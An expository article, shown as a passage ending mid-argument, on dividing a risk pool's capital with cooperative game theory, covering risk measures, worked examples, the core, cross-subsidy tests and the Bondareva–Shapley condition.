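# Sharing the capital of a risk pool: the core, the Shapley value and other methods from cooperative game theory

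## What a risk pool is and what its members have to divide

In a risk pool, several parties combine their exposure to loss and pay for losses from common funds. The members may be insurers, countries that face droughts or hurricanes, the business units of one bank, or individuals who insure each other. The members rarely all have a bad year at once, so the pool can usually hold a smaller reserve than they would need in total if each kept its own. Somebody then has to decide how much of the joint reserve each member provides. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to divide what parties gain by acting together, provides tests for judging a proposed division and rules for computing one.

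### Why a pool needs less capital

The economist Karl Borch published a small calculation in 1962 that shows where the saving comes from, and Lemaire retells it with rounded figures in *Cooperative Game Theory and Its Insurance Applications*. One hundred people each face a loss of 1 with probability 0.1. They set up a small insurance company and want its chance of running out of money to stay at about one in a thousand. Claims will average 10, and their standard deviation, the typical distance of the yearly total from that average, is 3. A margin of three standard deviations is roughly enough for that level of safety, so the company needs 10 + 9 = 19. A second group of one hundred people each face the same loss with probability 0.2. Their claims will average 20 with a standard deviation of 4, so they need 20 + 12 = 32.

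If the two companies merge, their averages still add up to 30. For independent risks, the squares of the standard deviations add, so the new standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the new safety margin is 15. The merged company needs 45, while the two separate companies needed 51 in total. The saving of 6 comes entirely from the safety margin and depends on the claims being independent. If the two groups' totals always rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 7, the margin would be 21, and the merger would save nothing.

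The African Union's insurance mechanism against extreme weather relies on the same effect across Africa. Droughts, floods and cyclones are unlikely to hit the whole continent in one year, so the countries need less money together than they would separately, according to African Risk Capacity's *Risk Pools*. In a leaflet for its members, African Risk Capacity (2015) put the reduction in emergency funds at more than half. That is the organisation's figure for its own product, and the reduction will vary with the countries that take part.

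Banks and insurers hold capital as a buffer against years of unusually large losses. Lenders know that some borrowers will default every year, and they cover the average loss, as a cost of business, through their prices and provisions. As the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision explained in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), capital is there to absorb the peaks above that average, which are rare, unpredictable in timing and potentially very large. Holding enough capital to cover the loss of every loan in one year would tie up money to little purpose, but holding less makes insolvency more likely. The usual compromise is to choose a small probability of insolvency and hold the capital that corresponds to it.

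Many authors still include the expected loss in the capital figure, as Lemaire does with the 19 and the 32. The saving is the same either way, because the pool's expected loss is exactly the sum of its members' expected losses, so including it raises the total of the separate requirements and the joint requirement by the same amount.

Dividing capital also differs from sharing losses after they happen. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, separate two decisions: who will bear which losses once the pool is running, and which premiums or side payments make that arrangement acceptable to everyone. The first determines how much the pool saves in total, and the second determines who gets the saving. Dividing capital is part of the second decision, and members agree on the division before anyone knows whose losses will be heavy.

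### From an uncertain loss to a capital figure

A risk measure is a rule that converts an uncertain loss into a single number. In *Properties of risk capital allocation methods*, Balog, Bátyi and colleagues (2014) interpret that number as the minimum cash that must be added to a portfolio to make it safe enough. This is the meaning that matters for a pool.

Two risk measures dominate practice. Value-at-risk is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with no more than a stated small probability. Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases. If a member's loss is equally likely to be 10, 6, 3 or 0, and the probability is set at an unrealistically high 25%, the value-at-risk is 6, because only the loss of 10 exceeds it. The expected shortfall is 10, because the worst quarter of cases contains only that loss. If the worst loss were 1,000 instead, the expected shortfall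 would rise to 1,000 but the value-at-risk would stay at 6. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, object to value-at-risk partly because it shows where the worst cases begin but not how bad they get. It is nonetheless the legal standard for insurers in the European Union. The rule in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, sets capital at the value-at-risk over one year with 99.5% confidence, so losses should exceed it in no more than one year in 200. For existing business, this capital covers only unexpected losses.

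Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and gave the name "coherent" to the measures that have them all. Written for losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: a member whose loss is never larger than another's, whatever happens, never needs more capital.
- Subadditivity: two parties together never need more capital than the sum of what they need apart.
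- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by the same factor multiplies the capital by that factor.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of a fixed amount raises the capital by exactly that amount.

A pool depends on subadditivity, because without it a merger could raise the total capital required. Expected shortfall has all four properties. Value-at-risk is not subadditive, and Acerbi and Tasche consider this so serious that they refuse to call it a risk measure. The two worked examples below use the simplest coherent measure, the largest possible loss, so that anyone can check the results by eye.

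### The pool as a cooperative game

Borch's two companies save 6 by merging, but the calculation doesn't determine how to divide the saving. An actuary might divide the joint safety margin of 15 in proportion to expected claims, which are 10 and 20. The companies then pay 15 and 30, and the first gets 4 of the 6. Dividing the margin in proportion to the margins the companies needed separately, 9 and 12, looks just as reasonable. The companies then pay about 16.4 and 28.6, and the second gets the larger part of the saving. Lemaire calls the first rule completely arbitrary, and the same could be said of the second.

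In addition to the two totals, game theory uses the capital that every possible group of members would need if it pooled only its own risks. N is the set of all members, S is any group within it, and c(S) is the capital that group needs, called its group cost. An empty group needs nothing. A pool of three has seven groups to consider (three single members, three pairs and the whole pool), and a pool of n members has 2ⁿ − 1. A split is a list of shares, x_1 for member 1, x_2 for member 2 and so on, that adds up to c(N). The members and the list of group costs together form a cooperative game. The group costs measure bargaining strength, because a member who saves the others a great deal can expect better terms than one who saves them nothing.

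Lemaire sets out the model's assumptions. Members can negotiate freely, make binding contracts, form their own groups and withdraw, and they all know the costs. They are dividing something, such as money, that can pass between them without loss and that they all value in the same way. Insurers or countries can actually withdraw. A trading desk cannot take its portfolio and leave the bank, but banks use the split to judge a unit's performance and decide which lines of business to expand, so an overcharged desk still has good reason to protest.

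Blier-Wong and Lauzier show how translation invariance (they call it cash additivity) reconciles the assumption about money with aversion to risk, which that assumption would otherwise exclude. The risk measure already includes the members' caution. If member 1 pays member 2 a fixed 5, member 1 needs exactly 5 more capital, member 2 needs exactly 5 less, and the total is unchanged. A pool can therefore first find the arrangement with the lowest total capital and then bargain over side payments. Their model is more general than the one here, because each member may have its own risk measure and a group's cost is the lowest total it can reach by redistributing its losses in any way. When all members use the same coherent measure, that total is the measure applied to the group's combined loss. They intend the theory for institutions, which evaluate risk in money, and think it less suitable for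 informal arrangements between households.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule now called the Shapley value, which charges each member the average amount it adds to the cost, over all the orders in which the members could join. Lemaire's 1991 survey introduced actuaries to this rule and to the core, the set of splits that no group could improve on by leaving, and illustrated both with insurance premiums. Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, proposed treating risk capital as such a game. The players are a firm's portfolios, a coherent risk measure gives the cost of each group, and the aim is to divide the benefit of diversification fairly. Denault first argued for the properties a fair rule should have, then looked in game theory for rules that have them, and chose one for games in which members can take part fractionally. Scaringi and Bianchetti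 (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, apply the approach inside a bank, where the players can be as small as single trades, and Blier-Wong and Lauzier apply it to pools of countries, insurers and firms.

### Two worked examples

Example A comes from Balog and colleagues. Three members face four equally likely states of the world, and each group's capital is its largest combined loss. Because the states are equally likely, this equals the expected shortfall in the worst quarter of cases.

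| Group | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Member 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Members 1 and 2 | 20 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Members 1 and 3 | 10 | 103 | 105 | 99 | 105 |
| Members 2 and 3 | 10 | 104 | 99 | 105 | 105 |
| All three | 20 | 107 | 105 | 105 | 107 |

In state 1 the two small members, 1 and 2, have their worst year and lose 10 each, while member 3 loses nothing, so the pool loses only 20. In state 2 member 3 loses 100 and the small members lose 3 and 4, for a total of 107. The pool loses 105 in each of states 3 and 4. It therefore needs 107, while the members would need 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 if each stood alone. The saving is 13 because members 1 and 2 would have to hold 20 between them on their own, but together lose only 7 in state 2, the pool's worst state.

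The crudest way to divide the saving of 13 is to charge every member the same, 107 ÷ 3, or about 35.67. Members 1 and 2 need only 10 each on their own, so they would pay more than three times that inside the pool. Both would leave, member 3 would have to hold 100 again, and the saving would be lost. The capital rule in this example is subadditive, which guarantees that pooling causes no loss but doesn't determine how the members divide the bill. Scaringi and Bianchetti write as if subadditivity by itself kept each member's charge below its stand-alone cost, but here the equal split overcharges two of the three members.

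Dividing the saving of 13 equally is more promising. Each member then pays about 4.33 less than it would alone, which makes 5.67, 5.67 and 95.67. But an equal division ignores how much the saving depends on each member. Members 1 and 2 save nothing as a pair, because their worst years coincide, so member 3 can point out that there would be no saving without it. Members 1 and 2 can point out in reply that member 3 saves only 5 with either of them alone, and that the other 8 appears only when both take part.

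Example B has two equally likely states, and capital is again the largest loss. Members 1 and 3 each lose 10 in the first state and 4 in the second. Member 2 loses 4 in the first and 10 in the second. Each needs 10 alone. Members 1 and 2 together lose 14 in either state, so they need 14, and the same holds for members 2 and 3. Members 1 and 3 both have their larger loss in the first state, so together they need 20 and save nothing by pooling. All three lose 24 in the first state and 18 in the second, so the pool needs 24 instead of 30.

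The saving of 6 is due to member 2, whose bad state is the good state of the other two. Members 1 and 3 need 20 together, and adding member 2 raises the requirement by only 4, to 24, although member 2 would need 10 alone. Under an equal split each member pays 8, which no single member would refuse. But members 1 and 2 would pay 16 between them, and they would need only 14 if they left together.

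## Working out how much capital each group would need alone

Members 1 and 2's complaint in Example B depends on one figure, the 14 they would need as a pair. That figure is easy to check because the example has only two states and uses whole numbers. In a real pool, someone has to decide who the members are, what a departing group could do, how to measure its risk and where to get the loss data. Each decision changes the group costs, which every method of division starts from.

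### Choosing the members

An analyst can break a firm down into divisions, products or risk factors, and Csóka and Pintér (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, use the same model for all of these. A finer breakdown takes more work, since ten members form 1,023 groups and twenty form more than a million, but a coarser one loses information. If the accounts in Example A treated members 1 and 2 as one division, the table would hold only three figures: 20 for that division, 100 for member 3, and 107 for everyone. It would no longer show that pooling member 3 with just one of the small members, whichever it is, saves 5. Inside a firm, the most useful unit is probably one whose manager can change its risk and has to answer for the capital charge.

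Whoever supplies the pool's equity may also be a party. *Fairness Principles for Insurance Contracts in the Presence of Default Risk* (Coculescu and Delbaen, 2020) includes the insurer as party 0 alongside its customers, because the insurer puts in capital at the start and takes whatever remains after the other payments.

The meaning of a group's cost can change with the choice of members. *Allocation of risk capital in a cost cooperative game* (Bernardi, Cerqueti and Palestini, 2018) takes financial institutions in distress as the members. The cost of a group is the damage its distress does to the healthy institutions, measured by the average change in their expected shortfall. The paper applies the method to the prices of insurance against default by eight eurozone governments between 2008 and 2014, with Germany as the healthy one. The method divides blame for contagion, but it doesn't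 show what a group would need if it left. The definition also doesn't ensure that two failures together do less harm than the sum of the harm each does separately.

### What a group could do on its own

Insurers and countries can leave a pool, so for them c(S) is a forecast of the capital a group would need after leaving. Blier-Wong and Lauzier assume that a departing group shares only its own members' losses. But an insurer that could buy reinsurance elsewhere might need less capital than this assumption implies, and a country that had to set up a new fund would face expenses that c(S) omits. A pool that overlooks the reinsurance market will overestimate how much it can charge before members leave.

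If every group of a bank's divisions pays no more capital than it would need alone, then every group also pays at least the capital that its presence adds to the rest of the firm. Csóka and Pintér offer this second reading of the test in reply to the objection that it seems odd to judge a split by whether divisions would want to leave, since they cannot. For the objection, they refer to Homburg and Scherpereel's *How should the cost of joint risk capital be allocated* (2008).

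In Example A, the firm holds capital of 107 with member 3 and would hold 20 without it, so member 3 adds 87. If member 3 paid only 80, members 1 and 2 would pay 27 between them, which is 7 more than the firm would need without member 3. They would be subsidising member 3, and they could object to that without threatening to leave.

This reply works well when the group in question is one division or a few. Management can close a division, and c(N) − c(S) is how much less capital the firm would need after closing the divisions outside S, which is a figure somebody might act on. The reply is less convincing for a group that contains nearly the whole firm, because no manager is considering what would remain after closing almost everything. The objection did not lead Homburg and Scherpereel to drop the core either. Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019) describe their work as a simulation study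 that compares allocation methods, focusing on whether the splits lie in the core.

The purpose of the split also affects which comparison is appropriate. One purpose is judging performance, and an earlier version of Csóka and Pintér's paper (2010) adds a second, setting internal capital requirements. The dissertation *Game-theoretic approaches to optimal risk sharing* notes that when managers are evaluated on the return they earn on allocated capital, the split has to seem fair to them. In *On the interaction between insurance risk, market risk and capital allocation*, Szule (2020) reports Gründl and Schmeiser's stricter view that a method can be assessed only against the economic goals of the company that uses it.

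A division's stand-alone figure is also artificial because an insurer's divisions share its capital. A large loss in any one segment could use up all of that capital (*Capital Allocation in the Property-Liability Insurance Industry*, 2012), so a division with an allocation of 10 can draw on far more than 10 in a bad year. As a separate company, it would have only its own 10, and its customers would have weaker protection.

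### Choosing the risk measure

Two independent loans are enough to show how value-at-risk fails subadditivity. Each loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. At the 95% level, losses may exceed the capital in no more than 5% of cases.

A single loan loses money in 4% of cases, which is below 5%, so its value-at-risk is 0. For the pair, the chance that neither loan defaults is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, which leaves a 7.84% chance of losing at least 100. That is above 5%, so 0 is no longer enough. Both loans default in only 0.16% of cases, so 100 is enough. Two lenders who need no capital separately therefore need 100 if they merge.

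Expected shortfall averages the worst 5% of cases. For one loan, these are the 4% in which it loses 100 and 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 80. For the pair, they are the 0.16% in which both default and 4.84% in which only one does, so the average is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) ÷ 5 = 103.2. The two lenders therefore need 103.2 if they pool their loans, compared with a total of 160 if they don't.

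| Risk measure | First loan | Second loan | Both loans | Change from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk, 95% | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 80 | 80 | 103.2 | −56.8 |
| Value-at-risk, 99% | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 100 | 100 | 116 | −84 |

The loans stay the same when the lenders merge. The extra 100 appears because each loan's chance of default is just under the threshold, while the chance that at least one of the two defaults is just over it. At 99%, both chances are above the threshold, and the saving is larger under value-at-risk than under expected shortfall. A pool whose members have rare, large losses could therefore appear harmful at one confidence level and very successful at another.

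A table meant to predict departures from a pool should use the capital rule that members would face after leaving. For insurers in the European Union, the law sets capital by value-at-risk, so the table should use value-at-risk too. When management compares divisions internally, it is free to choose the measure and has little reason to choose value-at-risk, which can raise the total capital requirement just because a merger crosses a threshold.

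Even a coherent measure leaves its level open. Example A uses the worst quarter of cases. With the worst half, each figure becomes the average of the two largest losses:

| Group | Worst quarter | Worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Member 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Member 3 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Members 1 and 2 | 20 | 13.5 |
| Members 1 and 3 | 105 | 104 |
| Members 2 and 3 | 105 | 104.5 |
| All three | 107 | 106 |

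The total saving falls from 13 to 9.5. Members 1 and 2 saved nothing as a pair before and now save 2.5, so some saving is now possible without member 3. The two small members also stop being interchangeable, because member 1 now saves slightly more with member 3 than member 2 does.

### When members can redistribute their losses

In Blier-Wong and Lauzier's more general model, members may measure risk differently, and a group can lower its cost by changing who bears what. Write L_i for member i's original loss, Y_i for the loss it bears after the exchange, and ρ_i for its own risk measure. The group cost is then

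c(S) = the minimum of Σ ρ_i(Y_i), over all ways of choosing the Y_i so that Σ Y_i = Σ L_i,

where both sums run over the members of S and the pieces must add up to the original total in every state.

Suppose an insurer and a reinsurer face four equally likely states. The insurer's losses are (12, 0, 0, 0), and it holds capital equal to its largest loss, so alone it needs 12. The reinsurer's losses are (0, 8, 4, 0), and it holds capital equal to the average loss in its two worst states, so alone it needs 6. Together they hold 18 if neither transfers risk to the other.

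If the reinsurer takes over everything, its losses become (12, 8, 4, 0), and the average of the worst two is 10. No other division gives a lower total. The insurer's rule never gives a smaller figure than the reinsurer's rule for the same loss, so any division costs at least as much as it would if both used the reinsurer's rule. That rule is subadditive, so the two pieces together cost at least 10. The group cost is therefore 10 and the saving is 8. Any fixed payment between 4 and 12 from the insurer to the reinsurer leaves neither worse off.

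Blier-Wong and Lauzier distinguish two sources of such gains, diversification and the capacity to bear risk. If the reinsurer held the insurer's loss in a separate account, it would need 6 for it where the insurer needed 12, a saving of 6 from capacity alone. Combining the two accounts lowers their total requirement from 12 to 10, and this further saving of 2 comes from diversification. The 6 is a real gain if the reinsurer's rule is more lenient for a good reason, such as a large balance sheet. If its supervisor merely requires less capital, the group has moved its losses to a place with weaker protection.

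With many members, the search for the best division could be long. Blier-Wong and Lauzier shorten it with a known theorem. When the risk measures are convex, which here means that the members are averse to risk, it is enough to consider divisions in which no member's share falls when the group's total loss rises.

Under this formula, c(S) can never exceed the sum of what the members need separately, because the permitted divisions always include the one in which each member keeps its own losses. This matters for anyone who uses value-at-risk. For the two loans at the 95% level, the formula gives 0, because each lender can keep its own loan and hold no capital. Merging no longer appears to increase the capital needed, but the pair now holds no capital against a loss that occurs in 7.84% of cases.

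### Estimating the figures

The analyst adds up the losses of a group's members in each scenario, as in the tables for Example A, and then applies the risk measure to the totals. The members' separate capital figures cannot be used instead, because they do not show which losses occur together.

The scenarios can come from past data or from a simulation. Using past data assumes that the future return will be one of the returns already observed, as Smilgins (2012) explains in *Allocation of Risk Capital*, a master's thesis that implements eight allocation rules in code. This method avoids guessing at a probability distribution, but it excludes any loss worse than the worst on record. A simulation can include worse losses, but it requires assuming a distribution. Smilgins warns that the normal distribution, though convenient, usually has much thinner tails than real returns.

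Either way, only a few scenarios determine the result. At the 99.5% level, the worst 0.5% of 10,000 simulated years is 50 years, and expected shortfall is the average loss in those 50 years. Thirty years of claims records would contain, on average, less than one such year. The worst scenarios also differ between groups. In Example A, state 1 determines the cost for members 1 and 2 together, state 2 for the whole pool, state 3 for members 1 and 3, and state 4 for members 2 and 3.

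The two loans show how large the error can be. Suppose an analyst doesn't know the true probabilities and simulates 1,000 scenarios. One loan will default in 40 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 50 scenarios, so each extra or missing default changes the estimate by about 2, and the estimate of 80 has a standard error of about 12. In roughly one run in twenty, the loan will default more than 50 times, and its estimated value-at-risk will be 100 when the true value is 0. For the pair, any expected shortfall above 100 comes from scenarios in which both loans default. A run contains 1.6 of these on average, and about one run in five contains none. Simulating 100,000 scenarios instead cuts the standard errors by a factor of ten.

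Errors in group costs matter most when a method uses the differences between them. In Example A, member 1 adds 107 − 105 = 2 to the cost of the other two. If member 2's loss in state 4 were 8 instead of 6, the cost of members 2 and 3 would rise to 107 and nothing else in the cost table would change. An error of less than 2% in one group cost would therefore reduce the amount member 1 adds from 2 to 0.

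Using the same scenarios for every group reduces this problem. An unusually severe set of scenarios raises both c(N) and the costs of the large groups within it, so subtracting one cost from another removes much of the error. Using the same scenarios also keeps the table consistent, because expected shortfall is subadditive for any fixed set of weighted scenarios, even an unrepresentative one. If the analyst runs a new simulation for each group, chance alone can make a merger look harmful.

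### When the pool itself can default

A pool that holds capital equal to its largest possible loss can always pay. A pool whose capital is set by expected shortfall or value-at-risk may fail to pay, in which case comparing c(S) with the sum of the members' separate requirements leaves out part of what they gain or lose by pooling.

In the example of the two loans, a lender on its own holds 80 against a possible loss of 100. It has a 4% chance of being 20 short, so its average shortage is 0.8. The merged lender holds 103.2 and runs short only if both loans default, which has a probability of 0.16%. The shortage is then 96.8, so the average is about 0.15, or 0.08 for each lender. The merger saves 56.8 of capital and also reduces the average uncovered loss by about nine-tenths, but a cost table includes only the saving in capital.

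The risk of default also falls unevenly on the members. In Coculescu and Delbaen's model, the company pays all claims in full as long as its capital K covers the total claims L. When L is larger than K, the company divides K among the members in proportion to their claims, so a member with a claim of L_i receives L_i × K ÷ L.

Suppose the pool in Example A held 100 instead of 107. In state 1, when the small members have their worst losses, claims total 20 and the pool pays them in full. It falls short by 7 in state 2 and by 5 in each of states 3 and 4, the states in which member 3 has its large losses. Over the four states, the pool fails to pay about 5.4% of member 3's claims, compared with 2.5% of member 1's and 2.7% of member 2's. Member 3's coverage is therefore less reliable, even though the same payment rule applies to all three members.

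Coculescu and Delbaen argue that premiums alone can't fix this. They treat the unpaid part of each claim as a residual risk, and use a second cooperative game over these risks to determine how much of the company's surplus each customer should receive in good years. They conclude that a fair contract with an insurer that may default has to specify a share in its profits as well as a premium. They take the insurer's own capital as given and assume that customers never pay extra after the event. Some mutual pools can ask their members for more money, and the cost of a shortage would then depend on which members have to pay.

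### Checking the finished table

Several mistakes are easy to catch before anyone divides anything:

- Every figure should use the same period, risk measure, level and set of scenarios, and the empty group should cost 0.
- The signs should agree. Csóka and Pintér, like many others, record losses as negative numbers and give each group a value equal to minus its risk, which reverses every inequality.
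- No two groups without a common member should need more together than apart. Three members give six such comparisons, and Example A passes them all, with equality for members 1 and 2. Ten members give 28,501, which a computer can check at once. A failure is possible under value-at-risk. Under expected shortfall with common scenarios, it means that there is a mistake in the data or the program.
- If no member ever makes a profit, adding a member should never lower a group's cost. Where losses are net of income, a member can hedge the others so well that the cost does fall, and such an entry is correct.
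- Adding a fixed 10 to one member's loss in every scenario should raise the cost of each group that contains it by exactly 10 and leave all the other costs alone.

These checks test only consistency, so a table can pass them all and still be inaccurate. To test accuracy, the analyst can repeat the whole calculation with fresh scenarios and see how much the smallest difference c(N) − c(N without i) changes. In Example A, that difference is 2. If it changes by as much as its own size from one run to the next, the calculation needs more scenarios before the pool chooses a method for dividing the capital.

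## Testing a split: ceilings, floors and the core

Anyone can use the table of group costs to check a proposed split. The check has to cover groups as well as single members. In Example B, the equal split passes when each member is checked alone, but members 1 and 2 would do better by leaving together.

### The ceiling and the floor

Write x(S) for the total that the members of a group S pay, and N∖S for everyone outside S. The stand-alone ceiling requires

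x(S) ≤ c(S) for every group S,

so no group pays more than it would need by itself. The marginal floor requires

x(S) ≥ c(N) − c(N∖S) for every group S,

so every group pays at least the capital that its presence adds to the rest of the pool.

Engineers and economists who planned dams used both rules before game theorists did. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, trace the ceiling to Ransmeier's 1942 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which already applied it to groups as well as to single users. They find the floor in American federal guidelines for river projects from 1950 onwards.

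The ceiling seems to be about keeping members in the pool and the floor about stopping them from living off each other. When the shares add up to exactly c(N), however, the two rules accept and reject the same splits. Suppose a split obeys every ceiling, and take any group S. The members outside S pay no more than they would need alone, so x(N∖S) ≤ c(N∖S). S pays whatever is left of the total:

x(S) = c(N) − x(N∖S) ≥ c(N) − c(N∖S).

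That is the floor for S. Starting the same subtraction from the floor for N∖S gives the ceiling for S. The amounts also match, so if S pays 7 above its ceiling, the others pay 7 below their floor.

The argument fails if the pool collects more than c(N). Suppose the members of Example A paid 12, 8 and 95, a total of 115. Member 1 would pay 2 more than its ceiling of 10, but members 2 and 3 would together pay 103, which is 6 more than their floor of 97. Member 1's extra payment would go into a surplus and subsidise nobody. Totals that differ from c(N) therefore need separate rules.

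### Who subsidises whom

The best-known interpretation of the two rules comes from the economist Gerald Faulhaber, who in 1975 applied cooperative game theory to the prices of public enterprises that produce several services with shared equipment. Faulhaber defined the prices of an enterprise that just covers its costs as subsidy-free if no group of customers pays more than it would pay for its own services alone. *Approaches To Public Utility Pricing*, a chapter on the Indian postal service, derives the floor from this definition by the subtraction above. Under the floor, each set of services must bring in at least what it adds to the total cost.

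*Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, from the country's competition regulator, the ACCC, uses the stand-alone test to detect the source of a subsidy and the incremental-cost test, which is the floor, to detect its recipient. In a pool that divides exactly c(N) among its members, finding either one identifies the other. When member 3 in Example A pays only 80, members 1 and 2 together subsidise member 3 by 7.

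Faulhaber did not think that passing these tests makes a split fair. Pittman (2010), in *Against the Stand-Alone-Cost Test in U.S. Freight Rail Regulation*, quotes Faulhaber's 1975 article to show that he was concerned with incentives: a price above the stand-alone cost gives some customers a reason to supply themselves, even where a single supplier is cheapest for everyone. A government that insists on such a price has to restrict entry. Young and colleagues go further and regard the floor as a general principle of fairness.

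Pittman also describes what can happen when money depends on a hypothetical c(S). The American rail regulator uses the ceiling to judge the rates of customers who can ship by only one railway. The customer has to design an imaginary, perfectly efficient railway for its traffic, down to the length of the passing sidings, and both sides then dispute every assumption. The regulator estimates that a customer's litigation costs in recent full cases came close to $5 million. Members of a capital pool have much less to argue about when the pool applies one risk measure to one set of scenarios. But a member that claims it could buy very cheap reinsurance elsewhere raises much the same problem as the shipper, because its claim also rests on hypothetical costs that others can dispute.

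### The core of the two examples

The core is the set of all splits that add up to c(N) and obey every ceiling, and therefore every floor. For Example A, the limits on single members are:

| Member | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 − 105 = 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 107 − 105 = 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 107 − 20 = 87 | 100 |

Member 3's ceiling also forces members 1 and 2 to pay at least 7 between them, so they can't both pay their floor. The splits that meet all the limits form a flat, five-sided region with these corners:

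| Corner split | Member 1 saves | Member 2 saves | Member 3 saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 87) | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| (10, 2, 95) | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| (2, 10, 95) | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| (5, 2, 100) | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| (2, 5, 100) | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Any weighted average of the corners is also in the core. Dividing the saving equally gives a split in the core, but dividing the bill equally charges both small members more than their ceilings. The core still allows very different splits here. Member 3 can receive the entire saving of 13 or none of it, and no group has a valid complaint in either case.

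In Example B, by contrast, the core contains only one split. Member 1's floor is 24 − 14 = 10, and its ceiling is also 10. The same holds for member 3, so both must pay exactly 10 and member 2 pays the remaining 4. This split, (10, 4, 10), gives member 2 the whole saving of 6.

Members 1 and 3 can each offer member 2 the same hedge, so competition between them drives their savings to zero. If member 1 paid only 9, for example, members 2 and 3 would have to pay 15, but could leave and pay only 14. As a test of stability, this is a good prediction of how bargaining might end among insurers that are free to leave. It is a much weaker test of fairness to members 1 and 3, because member 2 can't save anything either without at least one of them.

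### Pools with four or more members

With three members, checking a floor and a ceiling for each member is enough, which makes six comparisons. The ceiling for members 1 and 2 together is equivalent to the floor for member 3, the only member outside that pair. With four members, the members outside a pair form another pair, and limits on single members don't show whether either pair is within its ceiling.

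Suppose members 1 and 3 each lose 10 in one state, members 2 and 4 each lose 10 in another, and capital is the largest loss. Each member needs 10 alone, so each member's ceiling is 10. Any three need 20, and so do all four, so each member's floor is 0. Every charge in the split (7, 7, 3, 3) is within these limits. But members 1 and 2 never lose in the same state, so they need only 10 as a pair, and the split charges them 14.

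Young and colleagues found the same fault in a real plan. They combined 18 municipalities in southern Sweden into six units, labelled A, H, K, L, M and T, and estimated what every possible group of units would pay for its water supply. Supplying all six together would cost 83.82 million kronor. A method that American planners use for reservoirs kept every unit's share between its floor and ceiling, but it charged H, K and L a total of 29.80 million, when the three could supply themselves for 27.26 million. The method considers the cost each unit adds to the rest, but not the cost several add together. M adds 12.89 million to the cost of the other five and T adds 14.06 million, but together they add 34.87 million to the cost of the other four, because serving either one already incurs most of the expense of reaching both.

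Such mistakes seem to be common. Thirty years after the original article, Faulhaber (2005) complained in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* that users had often misunderstood and misapplied both tests.

A group's complaint is the amount by which it overpays, x(S) − c(S). For a small pool, a computer can calculate the complaint of every group and pick the largest. In the Swedish table, three groups have a positive complaint under the reservoir method: {H, K, L} with 2.54 million, {A, H, L} with 0.50 million, and {A, H, K, L} with 0.39 million.

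A larger pool can avoid listing the groups. Let z_i be 1 if member i belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and let L_i(s) be member i's loss in state s. When capital is the largest loss, the strongest complaint is the solution to this problem:

maximise Σ x_i z_i − t, subject to t ≥ Σ L_i(s) z_i in every state s.

Maximising the expression lowers t to the group's largest loss, c(S), so the expression equals the group's complaint. If the z_i may take any value from 0 to 1, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of scenarios. If the maximum is 0, no group has a positive complaint. If the maximum is positive and the solution contains fractions, the analyst has to restrict the z_i to 0 and 1 and solve again, which can take much longer. For the split (7, 7, 3, 3), the solution is the group of members 1 and 2, whose complaint is 4. Expected shortfall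 adds one variable per scenario, but the program remains linear.

Finding an acceptable split is a linear program as well:

minimise e, subject to x(S) ≤ c(S) + e for every group S except N, and Σ x_i = c(N).

If the smallest e is zero or negative, the core contains at least one split, and the solution is one of them. The analyst can also alternate between the two programs, starting with a few groups, solving for a split, finding the group with the strongest complaint against it, adding that group, and repeating until no group has a complaint.

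### When an acceptable split exists

In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the exact condition for the core to contain anything. Give each group S a weight λ_S of zero or more, chosen so that the weights of the groups to which a member belongs add up to 1, for every member. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every such choice of weights,

Σ λ_S c(S) ≥ c(N).

*Stable Allocations of Risk* (Csóka, Herings and Kóczy, 2007) gives the usual interpretation, in which each member has one unit of working time to divide among groups. For a risk pool, it is easier to picture members dividing their portfolios. With a weight of ½ on each pair, member 1 places half of its risk in a pool with member 2 and half in a pool with member 3, and the others do the same. The condition requires that no arrangement of part-sized pools be cheaper than one pool of everybody, where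 a group operating at half size costs half of c(S).

One half of the proof takes a line. If x is in the core, then

Σ λ_S c(S) ≥ Σ λ_S x(S) = Σ x_i = c(N),

where the first step uses the ceilings and the second uses the fact that each member's weights add up to 1. For the other half, consider the largest total that a pool could collect without breaking any ceiling. Finding it is a linear program, and every linear program has a twin, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the twin is the search for the weights that make Σ λ_S c(S) as small as possible. If even the cheapest arrangement of part-sized pools costs c(N) or more, the pool can collect c(N) without breaking a ceiling.

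Most choices of weights are redundant. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) calls a family of groups balanced if it admits positive weights of this kind, and minimal if no smaller family inside it is also balanced. Checking the minimal families is enough. For three members, apart from the whole pool itself, these are the three singles, each pair with the member it leaves out, and the three pairs with weights of ½. Subadditive costs pass all but the last automatically, which leaves one condition:

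½ × (c({1,2}) + c({1,3}) + c({2,3})) ≥ c(N).

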